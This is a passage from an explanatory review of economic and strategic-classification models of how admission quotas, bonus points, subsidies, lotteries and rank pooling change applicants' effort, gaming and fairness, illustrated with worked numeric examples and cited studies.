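If the school must now admit the same fraction of each group (demographic parity), students compete only within their own group. In each group, just enough students to fill its share of the seats work up to the point where any more effort would not be worth a seat. H is no longer shut out by a cut-off that only L finds worth reaching.

The table covers 1,000 applicants and uses the same reward of 800 and costs of 4 and 1 as above. In the first example, half the applicants belong to L and the school admits 10 percent. In the second, a fifth belong to L and the school admits 30 percent. The figures leave out luck, as the large-reward results allow.

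| | Half in L, 10% admitted: no correction | Half in L, 10% admitted: parity | A fifth in L, 30% admitted: no correction | A fifth in L, 30% admitted: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted from L | 100 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 200 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Admitted from H | 0 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 100 of 800 | 240 of 800 |
| Effort of those admitted from L | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Effort of those admitted from H | none admitted | 20 | 20 | 20 |
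| Average effort in L | 8 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Average effort in H | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Average quality of those admitted | 40 | 30 | 20 | 24 |

In the first example, parity lowers the quality of the admitted class by a quarter, because 50 students who worked to 20 replace 50 who worked to 40. But in the second, it raises quality by a fifth. Without the correction, everyone in L could get in by working to 20, since the marginal seats went to students from H who would not work beyond that level. Parity leaves L with 60 seats for 200 people, so they have to compete with each other.

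The general formulas use the ratio *r* = √(*C*_L/*C*_H), which is one half here, and the groups' shares of applicants, *p*_L and *p*_H. Quality without the correction, divided by quality with it, is

1/(*r* *p*_H + *p*_L) if L can fill all the seats, and *r*/(*r* *p*_H + *p*_L) if it cannot

The first expression is always above one and the second is always below one. If L is the majority, the first can't exceed 2, so parity never reduces the school's quality by more than half. The second result is more surprising, because choosing the applicants with the highest expected quality is the best a school can do if their behaviour is fixed, but not once they respond to the rule.

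Parity improves the admitted class only if the group that can prepare more easily makes up a smaller share of applicants than the share admitted. At New York's specialized high schools, about 15 percent of test-takers get offers, so that group would have to make up less than about 15 percent of test-takers. The condition is easier to meet at a university that admits half its applicants, if only a well-off minority can pay for tutoring.

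The effect on the disadvantaged group's effort is more dependable. Average effort in H rises in both examples, and Emelianov and colleagues show that for large rewards parity always raises the effort of the group that was underrepresented. Parity does not close the gap in preparation. H's average effort under parity is half of L's in both examples, because that ratio is *r*, which depends only on costs. L's average effort usually falls, but it can also rise if the school admits enough people. If the school in the second example admitted 60 percent of applicants, parity would raise average effort from 20 to 24 in L and from 10 to 12 in H.

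These results are compatible with the patronizing equilibrium. In the 2*s*(1 − *s*) example, lowering a very high standard also strengthened the incentive to prepare, and raising a cut-off that is already beyond a group's breaking point serves no purpose. In the contest, the fixed number of seats also prevents a quota from pushing the standard below the level at which the group's own members stop outbidding each other.

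### More seats, but little more net payoff

Outbidding other applicants takes effort, which must be weighed against the value of a seat. Emelianov and colleagues report how parity affects effort, admission rates and quality, but not how it affects net payoff, the value of a seat minus the cost of trying for it. The following derivation uses their model to work out that effect.

Under parity, some students in H work to 20 and the rest do almost nothing. Effort is equally hard for all of them, so the two choices must leave them equally well off, or students would switch from one to the other. Doing almost nothing brings almost no chance of a seat, so its net benefit is about zero. Working to 20 must therefore have a net benefit of about zero too, and it does, since the seat is worth 800 and the burden of the effort is 4 × 20²/2 = 800.

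Students in H also had zero net payoff before the correction. In the first example they didn't compete, and in the second those who competed were already putting in enough effort to cancel out any gain. Parity gives H another 140 seats in the second example, worth 112,000 in total, but the group puts in another 112,000 worth of effort to win them. When rewards are large, a disadvantaged group can therefore gain many seats but almost no net payoff, because the effort its members put into competing with each other offsets the value of the seats.

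The effect on L differs between the examples. In the first, its members' net payoff is about zero both before and after the correction. In the second, each member got a seat worth 800 for an effort costing 200 before the correction, a net payoff of 600, and under parity that also falls to zero. The groups end up with equal net payoffs, one of the meanings of fairness set out earlier, but this happens because L loses its advantage. The school is the clear winner because it gets a better-prepared class.

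A result this stark depends on everyone in a group being alike. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models applicants who differ in how much they value a seat, with the disadvantaged group expecting less from one on average. Everyone who values a seat above a certain level puts in effort equal to that level and gains the difference. Suppose the two groups are equally large, values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 in the advantaged group and between 0 and 80 in the other, and the school admits 10 percent of all applicants. A seat then requires effort of 80, so nobody in the disadvantaged group competes.

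If the school admitted 10 percent of each group, the price within the disadvantaged group would be 72 by the same formula. Winners in that group value their seats at 76 on average, so they would keep 4, or about 5 percent of the value. If the school admitted half of each group, the price would be 40 and the winners would keep a third of the value. The derivation is therefore nearly right for very selective schools but understates what winners keep at less selective ones.

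Celis and colleagues also tried the model on the 2024 results of JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. About 29 percent of the men and 19 percent of the women who sat it qualified. The model reproduces that gap if women value qualifying at 88 percent of what men do. Because the estimate attributes the whole gap to this one cause, it can't show that women value qualifying less, but it does show that a difference in motive this small would be enough to produce the gap.

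The outlook for applicants is also less bleak because preparation usually takes years, and students can see along the way how they are doing. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyses contests that work like a tug-of-war, in which a player who falls behind concedes and the leader then wins easily. Total effort falls short of the prize's value by at least a fixed proportion, however large a lead it takes to win. Discouragement partway through therefore leaves some of that value for whoever is ahead.

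Effort may also be worth something in itself. *The Race for Elite Destinations* (2026), a model of educational competition in Korea, distinguishes effort that only improves a student's rank from education that makes her more productive. If everyone does more of the first kind, the cut-off rises and cancels out the extra effort. The second kind keeps its value whoever gets the seat. If a correction gets students in H to learn more algebra, it leaves them better off even if all of them are indifferent about the contest. That may not be true if it leads them to drill old test papers instead.

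### Where the result depends on the assumptions

The strongest challenge to this view comes from the model in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education* (Saattvic, 2025), which has one cut-off and students who differ widely in ability and parental support. Students choose how hard to work, and those whose grades reach the threshold go to university. A correction lowers the threshold for the disadvantaged group, say from 80 to 70. A student who had settled for 50 because 80 was too far away may now try for 70. Another, who had been straining to reach 80, can stop at 70. Average effort rises if there are more students like the first than like the second, and falls if there are fewer. Saattvic concludes that the direction can't be determined from theory.

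The other two contest models give the second student little reason to ease off. In Cotton and colleagues' model, she can get a better seat if she keeps working. In Emelianov and colleagues' model, she and her rivals are identical, and their competition raises the cut-off until she can no longer save any effort. In a real disadvantaged group, some students will have been close to the old cut-off, and a large enough correction lets all of them ease off. Saattvic cites a study of Indian engineering colleges where the threshold was 480 points out of 800 for upper-caste applicants and 182 for lower-caste ones. Many students could score between those two thresholds. The encouraging effect should be strongest where almost nobody in the group came near the old cut-off and the correction brings the new one just within reach.

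Some of the other assumptions matter less. Emelianov and colleagues suppose that the school can observe effort directly. If it sees only a noisy score, their findings about noise reverse, and with equal costs the group that is harder to assess loses out. Their findings about costs don't change. With more than two groups, they expect cost to determine which groups drop out first and noise to matter only between groups with equal costs. Real families' costs vary continuously, so discouragement would probably spread gradually through a population, without whole groups giving up at once.

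Students also have to know the rule. Parcoursup, France's national university application platform, has quotas for students on need-based scholarships. According to *Quotas for scholarship recipients* (2025), applicants saw only a general paragraph saying that quotas existed for the first two years. The platform later showed the figure for each programme. The quotas guarantee a minimum number of offers and depend on the share of scholarship students among a programme's applicants, so even a well-informed student couldn't easily have worked out how much a quota would help her. Quotas of unknown size can still encourage students, but how much depends on how helpful students guess they will be.

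Finally, the comparison of equilibria assumes that applicants reach one. Emelianov and colleagues simulated applicants who learn from experience. If students respond each year to what the previous year's applicants did, effort never settles. Both groups work harder each year until the competition becomes too intense for one, which drops out. The other continues until it also gives up, and the cycle restarts from almost no effort. Average effort over the cycle is well above the equilibrium level in both groups. If students instead respond to the average of all past years, their average effort approaches the equilibrium level.

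Families in Chicago can look up last year's minimum score, which is the kind of information that produces cycles in effort. Differences between applicants probably dampen these cycles, since people who find studying easier or harder don't all give up in the same year. When Celis and colleagues simulated a contest among applicants who valued seats differently, behaviour settled close to the predicted equilibrium with 600 applicants or more. But the simulation started near that equilibrium and let behaviour change only in small steps, so it is better evidence that applicants would stay there than that they would reach it. If effort does move in cycles, comparing the year before a quota with the year after could show a rise or fall that the quota didn't cause.

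## The view that unequal costs of raising a score are the root problem

In the contest model of Emelianov and colleagues, the gap in preparation depended only on what preparation cost each group, so equal admission rates did not close it. A third view treats this difference in cost as the root problem. On this view, if richer applicants can raise any score at lower cost than poorer ones, quotas and adjusted cut-offs leave the cause in place, and the richer applicants will pull ahead again on whatever the school measures next. Most of the theory behind this view comes from strategic classification, a branch of computer science that studies decision rules when the people being judged can change the data the rules use.

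The cost of raising a score includes more than fees. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, treat the same fee as a higher cost for a disadvantaged family because the money matters more to that family. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, also count a lack of information as a cost. Many high-achieving students from low-income families never apply to selective colleges, although financial aid would often make those colleges cheaper for them.

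### Announcing a rule and anticipating the response

*Strategic Classification* (2015) set out the basic game. The school moves first by publishing its rule. Each applicant then alters her file only if doing so gets her in and costs no more than the seat is worth. The school sees the files only after any changes, but it can predict this response and choose its rule accordingly.

Suppose a seat is worth $40,000 and each extra point on a test costs $2,000 in coaching that teaches only the test's tricks. Nobody will buy more than 20 points, so a school that wants students whose honest score would be 60 or more can set the cut-off at 80. Only those students will find it worth paying to reach the cut-off, so the school makes no mistakes. But students with honest scores between 60 and 80 have to buy points they wouldn't have needed if nobody gamed the test.

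Now suppose that only group A pays this price. Group B pays $4,000 per point, so its members will buy at most 10 points. Each group has 100 applicants with honest scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, so 40 in each group are qualified. The school must use one cut-off for everyone.

| | Cut-off 60 | Cut-off 70 | Cut-off 75 | Cut-off 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified students admitted, group A | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
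| Unqualified students admitted, group B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qualified students rejected, group A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qualified students rejected, group B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of reaching the cut-off from an honest 65, group A | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of reaching the cut-off from an honest 65, group B | $0 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Average cost for all qualified students, group A | $0 | $2,500 | $5,625 | $10,000 |
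| Average cost for all qualified students, group B | $0 | $5,000 | $11,250 | $20,000 |

Two equally able students, one from group A and one from group B, would each score 65 honestly. At a cut-off of 60, both get in without paying anything, but so do 30 unqualified students who bought points. If the school raises the cut-off to 70 to deter gaming, the student in group A has to pay $10,000 to get in and the student in group B has to pay $20,000. At 80, the student in group A pays $30,000 for a seat worth $40,000, but the student in group B would have to pay $60,000, so she gives up.

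No single cut-off avoids the problem. Between 70 and 80, raising the cut-off by one point keeps out one more unqualified student from group A and one more qualified student from group B. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that when one group can game the score more easily, the only mistakes made by any single rule worth using are admitting unqualified members of that group and rejecting qualified members of the other. This holds however the school weighs the two kinds of mistake.

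The school in this game admits everyone who passes. A school with a fixed number of seats can end up in the same position without trying to deter anybody. If it has 80 seats and gives them to the highest scorers, gaming pushes the cut-off up to 75, and group A gets 45 seats while group B gets 35.

Like the earlier models, the game assumes that students know the rule. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys work in which people overshoot or undershoot the cut-off because they misjudge how much each input counts. Standard methods for anticipating gaming perform poorly when applicants don't respond exactly as predicted.

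### Who pays for deterring gaming

Two papers presented at the same conference in January 2019 drew out what this means for fairness. Milli and colleagues wrote one of them. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that qualified applicants would have to pay to get in, whether or not they would choose to pay it. The last two rows of the table show this burden for each group. Any cut-off that makes the school more accurate than it would be by ignoring gaming also raises the burden. If group B's costs are κ times group A's, and qualified students in both groups start with the same spread of scores, then

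gap in burden = (κ − 1) × group A's burden

In the table, κ is 2, so the gap equals group A's burden. The gap grows from $2,500 at a cut-off of 70 to $10,000 at 80.

A gap in burden can also arise when costs are equal, if qualified members of one group start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues give the example of a qualified non-native speaker of English who makes grammatical errors in an application. In their case study of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the cut-off for a loan widened the gap at every cost per point they tried. They assumed these costs, so the case study can't show how much anyone spent.

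Milli and colleagues suggest that institutions should often accept some gaming and use a cut-off between the naive one and the most accurate one. A university could also drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if it adds little accuracy. Neither step removes all the unfairness of a cut-off. If the cut-off is 80, a student in group A with an honest score of 79 has to pay $2,000 to reach it, while a student with an honest 80 pays nothing. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that fixed cut-offs always treat some nearly identical people this differently.

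### How a subsidy can hurt the people who receive it

Hu and colleagues showed in the other 2019 paper that paying part of group B's costs can leave both groups worse off, even though this looks like the obvious remedy if unequal costs are the problem.

Suppose the school in the example above starts with a cut-off of 70, because it minds rejecting a qualified student slightly more than admitting an unqualified one, and each mistake costs it about $70,000. It then offers to pay half of group B's coaching bills. A point now costs students in both groups $2,000, so the school can raise the cut-off to 80 and make no mistakes. It spends $400,000 on subsidies and saves $700,000 by avoiding ten mistakes.

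Only the school ends up better off. The student in group B with an honest score of 65 used to pay $20,000 for 5 points. She now needs 15, and her share of the bill is $30,000. Another student in the group, with an honest 75, used to get in without paying and now pays $10,000. Nobody in group B gains a seat, because all 40 qualified students were already getting in. In group A, ten unqualified students lose their seats, and many of the others pay more.

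In Hu and colleagues' main example, the school pays 44 percent of group B's costs and raises the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some qualified students in group B who used to get in are now rejected, and those who still have to raise their scores pay more than before, even with the subsidy. A subsidy can hurt both groups even if the school considers rejecting a qualified student twice as bad as admitting an unqualified one.

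The higher cut-off causes the harm, and Hu and colleagues note that a conscientious school could avoid the harm by classifying applicants as it did before. That would take some restraint, because if the school in the example kept its cut-off at 70, ten unqualified students from group B would use the subsidy to get in.

The result is milder with a fixed number of seats. If the school has 80 seats, the subsidy moves the cut-off from 75 to 80 and group B's share rises from 35 seats to 40. But the group's spending on coaching also rises by $200,000, which equals the value of the five extra seats. Making gaming impossible for everyone would have been better, because a cut-off of 60 would then have admitted the same 80 qualified students at no cost to anyone.

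### When a higher score means more learning

All of this assumes that the extra points reflect no real learning. Hu and colleagues make this simplifying assumption about SAT preparation, though they acknowledge that courses also teach some content. If the points do reflect learning, the money isn't wasted, and Milli and colleagues accept that the burden may then be justified.

Podimata describes the usual way to model the difference between gaming and effort, which researchers in this field usually call "improvement". Some inputs are causal, so changing them changes how well prepared the student is, while others are only correlated with preparation. A school that wants to reward improvement and not gaming has to know which inputs are causal. Miller and colleagues (2020), whose work Podimata summarizes, showed that designing a rule to do this is equivalent to working out the causes, which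 is hard to do from admissions files. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), research on strategic classification still deals mainly with gaming.

Whether a subsidy helps can depend on whether it pays for learning or for test preparation. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* contrasts subsidies for real investment, such as tuition at a top high school, with subsidies for test preparation. In that model, a large enough subsidy for learning raises the share of the disadvantaged group that qualifies, even if the school's assessments are imperfect, though the advantaged group may invest less in some of the new equilibria. The case for lowering costs is therefore much stronger for algebra lessons than for test tricks, and a programme that pays for both could help or do harm.

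### When a fairness constraint encourages cheating

Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, study how a fairness constraint affects gaming. In their model, an unqualified applicant can pay someone qualified to take the exam for her. She does so if the price, which varies from person to person, is less than the value of the improvement in her chance of passing. That improvement is the qualified person's chance of passing minus her own.

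The same difference gives honest students their reason to prepare in Coate and Loury's model, where it is largest at a middling standard. A correction that lowers a very high standard to the middle therefore raises the gain from hiring an impostor by as much as the gain from preparing, and one that lowers it much too far reduces both. So encouraging effort can conflict with discouraging cheating, unless the school can make cheating harder in another way, such as by checking identities.

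A fairness constraint's effect on cheating depends on where each group's admission standard starts and how far it moves. Suppose group A is large and mostly qualified, and group B is small and mostly unqualified. Equalizing their admission rates raises group A's low standard slightly towards the middle, which encourages cheating there. It can lower group B's high standard to well below the middle, which discourages cheating there. If both groups are mostly qualified, or both mostly unqualified, a constraint can discourage cheating in both. When cheating is easy, a constraint may encourage it in both groups. Zhang and colleagues found this last pattern in a simulation with credit scores for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

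A school that anticipates cheating will move its standards away from the middle even without a constraint. It becomes stricter with a mostly unqualified group and more lenient with a mostly qualified one, which can widen the gap between them. But if both groups are mostly unqualified and the better-placed one can cheat easily, the school raises that group's standard most, and the gap can shrink or reverse. Being able to cheat easily then hurts the group as a whole, because the school discounts its scores. It helped in the earlier example only because the school had to use the same cut-off for both groups.

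### When a rule leads students to improve instead

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model applicants who can game, improve or do nothing. Improvement costs more than gaming but usually raises the score further. In their simulations, gaming costs 20 percent of the value of a seat and adds 7 to 45 points on what amounts to a 100-point scale. Improvement costs 30 percent and adds 45 to 85 points for an unqualified applicant.

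An unqualified student with a score of 45 will game if the cut-off is 50, because gaming is certain to get her in and is easier than studying. If the cut-off is 80, she will study, because gaming has only about a one-in-four chance of adding enough points, while studying is certain to add them. When improvement is easy enough to be worthwhile, students just below the cut-off tend to game, those further down improve, and those furthest away may do nothing. When it is too hard, nobody improves and a higher cut-off changes only who games.

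Under the conditions that Alhanouti and Naghizadeh assume, a school that anticipates how applicants will respond sets a higher cut-off than one that doesn't. Unqualified students then game less and improve more. Qualified students also improve more, but some who would have got in on their honest scores now have to game, which is the burden that Milli and colleagues described.

A fairness constraint can undo part of the benefit. If the school equalizes admission rates by lowering group B's cut-off and raising group A's, more students in group B can get in by gaming, so fewer of them improve. The opposite happens in group A. In the simulations, the damage was greatest when the decision-maker ignored applicants' responses, because it then lowered the disadvantaged group's cut-off a lot. A decision-maker that anticipated those responses expected some of the group to improve, so it lowered the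 cut-off only modestly. With or without the constraint, it ended up with more qualified people in both groups than one that ignored them.

The sizes of these effects are doubtful. The simulations draw on reports that improvement adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, on a scale from 300 to 850, but they let improvement cover 45 to 85 percent of the whole scale. An effect that large makes a high cut-off look more motivating than it probably would be for a student years behind in mathematics. The model shows that corrections can shift students from studying to gaming, but it gives both groups the same costs, so it can't show whether unequal costs make that shift worse.

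### Changing the costs or changing the rule

People who see unequal costs as the root problem would rather pay for teaching or choose inputs that money can't easily improve. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) cites work by Keswani and Celis (2023) on designing the rule to lower the disadvantaged group's costs.

Supporters of quotas and bonuses can reply that the most important causes of unequal costs, such as a weak primary school or an evening job, take years to change, while a quota can change who gets in next autumn. The theory supports this reply more than the third view suggests. In the example with two prices for coaching, if the school sets the cut-off at 80 and gives group B a bonus of 10 points, it admits all 80 qualified students and nobody else. The student in group B with an honest score of 65 pays $20,000, less than the $30,000 her counterpart in group A pays. The mistakes came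 from the combination of unequal costs and a single cut-off, and changing either one removes them.

With the bonus, everyone still buys useless points. The school also has to know how much costs differ between the groups. A rich student in group B who could buy points at group A's price would get in with a score of only 50 before buying any. Where the law forbids using group membership, the school would need a proxy for cost, such as family income.

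Separate rules for each group also have mixed results when students can truly improve. In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, such rules give the best possible outcome if the school can perfectly identify the qualified members of each group. If it can't, they may keep a group that starts with few qualified members in that position, much as in Coate and Loury's model. Coate and Loury's model also counts against the view that unequal costs are the root problem, because its two groups had identical costs and still ended up unequally prepared.

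Evidence on costs could settle part of this disagreement, but the theoretical work contains very little. Zhang and colleagues assumed a range of cost distributions because they had no real data on what manipulation costs. Supporting the third view would require measuring what families with different incomes spend to gain the same number of points and how much of the gain is real learning, and showing that cheaper preparation changes who gets in after the cut-off has adjusted. Those who expect corrections to strengthen effort would need to show that students respond to a quota by learning more, not just gaming more, while their costs are still higher. Those who expect corrections to weaken effort would need to find favoured students whose effective cut-off is so low that they can get in without learning more.

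## How quotas, bonus points and lotteries change effort

Much of the disagreement over whether corrections weaken or strengthen effort comes from studying different corrections. Coate and Loury did not limit the number of seats, while Cotton and colleagues and Emelianov and colleagues allocated a limited number. Comparing several designs in the same contest helps show how much of the disagreement is due to design.

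### One seat and two applicants

*Student incentives and preferential treatment in college admissions* (Pastine and Pastine, 2012) uses a simple contest in which two students compete for one seat, the higher score wins, and luck plays no part. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the loser's effort is spent too. Suppose the seat is worth $40,000 to both students, and a point of preparation costs $400 for the low-cost student and $800 for the high-cost student. Neither will spend more than the seat is worth, so the low-cost student will prepare for at most 100 points and the high-cost student for at most 50.

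Neither student can settle on a fixed amount of work, because the other would then either just beat it or give up. In equilibrium, both choose how much to do at random. The low-cost student is equally likely to do any amount from 0 to 50 points. The high-cost student does nothing half the time and otherwise does anything from 0 to 50 points, and she wins the seat 25 percent of the time. Each point she adds raises her chance of winning by 2 percentage points, which is worth $800, exactly what the point costs her.

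Here is what a point buys her under three corrections, before anyone else reacts:

- With a fixed bonus of 20 points, she has a 40 percent chance without working. Each point still buys 2 percentage points, but only up to 30, where she is already sure to win.
- With a proportional bonus that doubles her score, each point buys 4 percentage points, worth $1,600, up to 25 points.
- With separate competition, she faces another high-cost student, who does nothing half the time. Her first point lifts her chance from 25 to 51 percent, and each further point buys 1 percentage point.

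(Separate competition needs two applicants of each kind, so it takes two of these contests and re-pairs the four students.)

The table shows the outcome under each rule after rivals react. The results for the fixed bonuses are based on Pastine and Pastine's formulas, and the last two rows are based on the same reasoning.

| Rule | Average effort, low-cost | Average effort, high-cost | High-cost student's chance | Average preparation of those admitted | Net payoff, low-cost | Net payoff, high-cost |
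|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25 | 12.5 | 25% | 29 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Bonus of 20 points | 45 | 12.5 | 25% | 44 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Bonus of 50 points | 75 | 12.5 | 25% | 67 | $0 | $0 |
| Bonus of 71 points | 50 | 4 | 50% | 47 | $0 | $16,600 |
| Doubled score | 50 | 25 | 50% | 50 | $0 | $0 |
| Separate competition | 50 | 25 | 50% | 50 | $0 | $0 |

### Why a fixed bonus can fail

A bonus of 20 points does nothing for the student it is meant to help. Her rival simply works 20 points harder, which leaves her with the same chance of a seat and the same reason to study. This goes on until the bonus reaches

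*V*/*c*_L − *V*/*c*_H = 100 − 50 = 50 points

where *c*_L and *c*_H are the two students' costs per point. A college that cares only about preparation would choose exactly this bonus. It would get a much better-prepared class, and no more disadvantaged students than if it had ignored background altogether.

To give the two students equal chances, the college has to raise the bonus to about 71 points. At that level, the low-cost student gives up 41 percent of the time, and the high-cost student does a third of the work she did before. Pastine and Pastine open with Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in a 2003 case about the University of Michigan's law school. Thomas argued that Black applicants who were nearly sure of a place with a score of 155 on the entrance test had no incentive to prepare for a higher score. In this model, his argument holds for large bonuses, but a small bonus doesn't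 change the favoured student's effort.

Universities have used fixed bonuses. The University of Michigan's undergraduate college added 20 points on a 150-point scale until the Supreme Court ruled the practice out in 2003.

Pastine and Pastine prefer a proportional bonus, which Qiang Fu had analysed in 2006. It makes each hour of the disadvantaged student's work count for more, whereas she gets fixed points whether she works or not. Work is twice as burdensome for her in the example, so doubling her score makes the contest even, and both students do twice as much work as before. But the 50-point bonus still produces the better-prepared class, 67 points against 50, because it makes the advantaged student work so hard. The proportional bonus is better only for a college that also wants students from both backgrounds.

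An earlier version, Pastine and Pastine (2011), in *Preferential Treatment in College Admissions and Student Incentives*, adds a point in favour of the third view. If unequal costs cause the gap, a policy that attacks those costs can improve preparation, diversity and the score gap at once. The example bears this out. If the high-cost student's cost fell to $400 a point, both students would average 50 points of effort and have even chances, and the one admitted would average 67. (The subsidy itself would cost something, of course.)

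Under the model, a ban on racial preferences should also leave the make-up of the class unchanged if the university had been giving only a mild fixed bonus. After California's ban, the minority share of freshmen at Berkeley fell from 22 percent in 1997 to 12 percent in 1998. Pastine and Pastine infer that Berkeley's preferences had been strong. The fall could equally mean that other applicants had never offset the bonus point for point.

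### What luck changes

The student who finds effort easier can fully cancel the other student's bonus because only effort and the bonus affect the result in this model. Most contests also involve luck, and a fixed bonus can then motivate both students.

In a tournament with luck, an extra point matters only if the two scores would otherwise have been almost level. Its value is therefore

*V* × *g*(*d*)

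where *d* is the expected gap between the two scores after any bonus, and *g*(*d*) is the chance, per point, that luck closes exactly that gap. This is largest when the contest is even. A bonus that narrows the gap gives both students more reason to work, and one that overshoots gives both less.

Suppose two students compete, and an extra point is worth $400 to each when they are even, less $4 for every point of gap between them, whoever is ahead. The low-cost student's next point costs her $8 times her effort so far. Her rival's cost also rises with effort, but more steeply, and the rival receives a 40-point bonus. If the rival's disadvantage is severe, at $40 times effort, the bonus makes the contest even and raises the low-cost student's effort from 36 points to 50 and the rival's from 7 to 10. If the disadvantage is slight, at $10 times effort, the same bonus far exceeds the original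 gap of 9 points, and the low-cost student's effort falls from 45 to 33 and the rival's from 36 to 27.

Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt found this pattern in a laboratory in 1992. According to Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel (2010), in *The Incentive Effects of Affirmative Action in a Real-Effort Tournament*, subjects chose a level of effort and paid money for it. Schotter and Weigelt gave some subjects higher costs and then compensated them through the tournament's rule. This correction raised effort significantly when the disadvantage was severe but lowered it when the disadvantage was slight. They also found that removing rules that discriminated against one side raised everybody's effort. Buying a number from a price list is very different from studying, but it let them control the size of the disadvantage, which nobody can do with real applicants.

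In an experiment with a real task and a real difference in training, Calsamiglia and colleagues paired 336 pupils aged 10 to 13 from two similar private schools in Barcelona, only one of which taught small sudoku puzzles in its mathematics classes. In each pair, whoever solved more puzzles in half an hour won a €7 book voucher. Some of the untrained pupils got a fixed bonus of 8 or 20 puzzles, and others got an extra puzzle for every one or every two they solved.

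All four bonuses worked about equally well. The untrained pupils averaged 23 puzzles without a bonus and solved about four more with one, after adjusting for ability, age and school grades. Their share of wins rose from 23 to 51 percent. Most trained pupils also worked harder, but the most able worked less hard. The raw averages changed much less than the adjusted ones, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But there is no sign of the fixed bonus failing as it does in the all-pay auction.

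Luck may explain the difference, since scores within each school varied enormously. Calsamiglia and colleagues offer another explanation, that the untrained pupils knew the task too poorly to judge what a bonus was worth. The pupils also had to concentrate for only half an hour, which is different from doing three years of homework.

The average response to a correction can hide opposite responses within a group. Bracha, Cohen and Conell-Price, in *The Heterogeneous Effect of Affirmative Action on Performance*, ran a laboratory tournament using mathematics questions from a graduate admissions test. A correction in favour of women raised the scores of low-ability women and lowered those of high-ability women. Saattvic's model predicts the same split.

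Separate competition avoids part of this problem because a strong student in the favoured group still has to beat other strong students in it. It is also meant to relieve the discouragement effect. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) reports laboratory evidence of this effect. Subjects tried less hard against a stronger opponent than against an equal, but no less hard against a weaker one.

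### Lotteries and tiers

All these designs have a sharp cutoff between admission and rejection. A school can instead make admission partly random, so that a slightly higher score brings only a slightly higher chance of admission.

In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2022) model a school with a fixed number of seats that sorts applicants into tiers by score, each with its own chance of admission. Applicants in a tier work just hard enough that those below don't find it worthwhile to catch up. In equilibrium, competition therefore doesn't change anyone's tier, only how much effort they need to stay in it.

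The next table applies the skill, effort and cost functions from their illustrations to a school that can admit 20 percent of applicants. Half the applicants are disadvantaged, meaning they earn a fifth fewer points for the same skill and effort.

| | Top 20% admitted | Lottery among top 40% | Lottery among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of those admitted (first rule = 100) | 100 | 63 | 0 |
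| Average score of all applicants (first rule = 100) | 100 | 126 | 0 |
| Effort, as a share of the seats' value | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| Admission rate, advantaged group | 29% | 23% | 20% |
| Admission rate, disadvantaged group | 11% | 17% | 20% |

The partial lottery lowers the average score of admitted students by more than a third. But it raises the average score of applicants as a whole, because twice as many of them have a chance of admission and therefore a reason to prepare. It also narrows the gap between groups without using group membership. For example, under the strict cut-off, two students at the 95th percentile of skill, one from each group, both get in, but after subtracting effort the advantaged student keeps 69 percent of the seat's value and the disadvantaged student keeps 23 percent. Under the partial lottery, the advantaged student's share falls to 45 percent and the disadvantaged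 student's rises to 38 percent.

The full lottery looks worse in the model than it would be in practice, because these functions give a score of zero to anyone who doesn't study. The model also assumes that applicants gain nothing from studying apart from the seat, which makes the lottery look better.

More randomness always lowers the school's own payoff when there are only two tiers, but Liu and colleagues show that it need not when there are three. If a few applicants are far ahead of the rest, a cut-off gives them no reason to do more than clear it. If the school instead guarantees admission only to the top tier and makes it likely for the next, those applicants compete with each other again.

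### Pooling test ranks

Tiers can also decide which college a student attends. Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, study countries where students with the best scores on a central test get the best colleges. They propose giving the same score to everyone within a certain range of ranks, then using a lottery to assign those students the college places that group would have filled anyway.

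This can make every student better off in expectation, including the one at the top of the pooled range, who gives up a sure place at a better college. Suppose seats range evenly in value from nothing to $40,000 and the pool covers everyone. If able students are common, the competition is fierce, and the best student might spend $26,700 worth of effort on the best seat and keep $13,300. A random seat is worth $20,000 on average and takes no effort, so she prefers the pool. If able students are rare, she might win the best seat for $13,300 and keep $26,700, and pooling would hurt her. Krishna and colleagues prove that pooling a single range benefits everybody exactly when it doesn't harm the student at its top, which happens when

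average seat value across the students in the range ≥ average seat value across the abilities in the range

The left side counts each student once, while the right side gives each level of ability equal weight, however few students have it. The left side is larger when students are concentrated at higher levels of ability.

Krishna and colleagues used Turkish data to test whether the condition holds in practice. They estimated how much students value a better placement from their decisions to retake the entrance exam, and the burden of preparing from their choices of schools and private courses. In a simulated contest based on those estimates, pooling the bottom 63 percent of scores raised students' average net payoff by 32 percent. The pooled students gained 83 percent, and the rest were no worse off. Pooling the bottom 52 percent would help regardless of how the seats' values were distributed.

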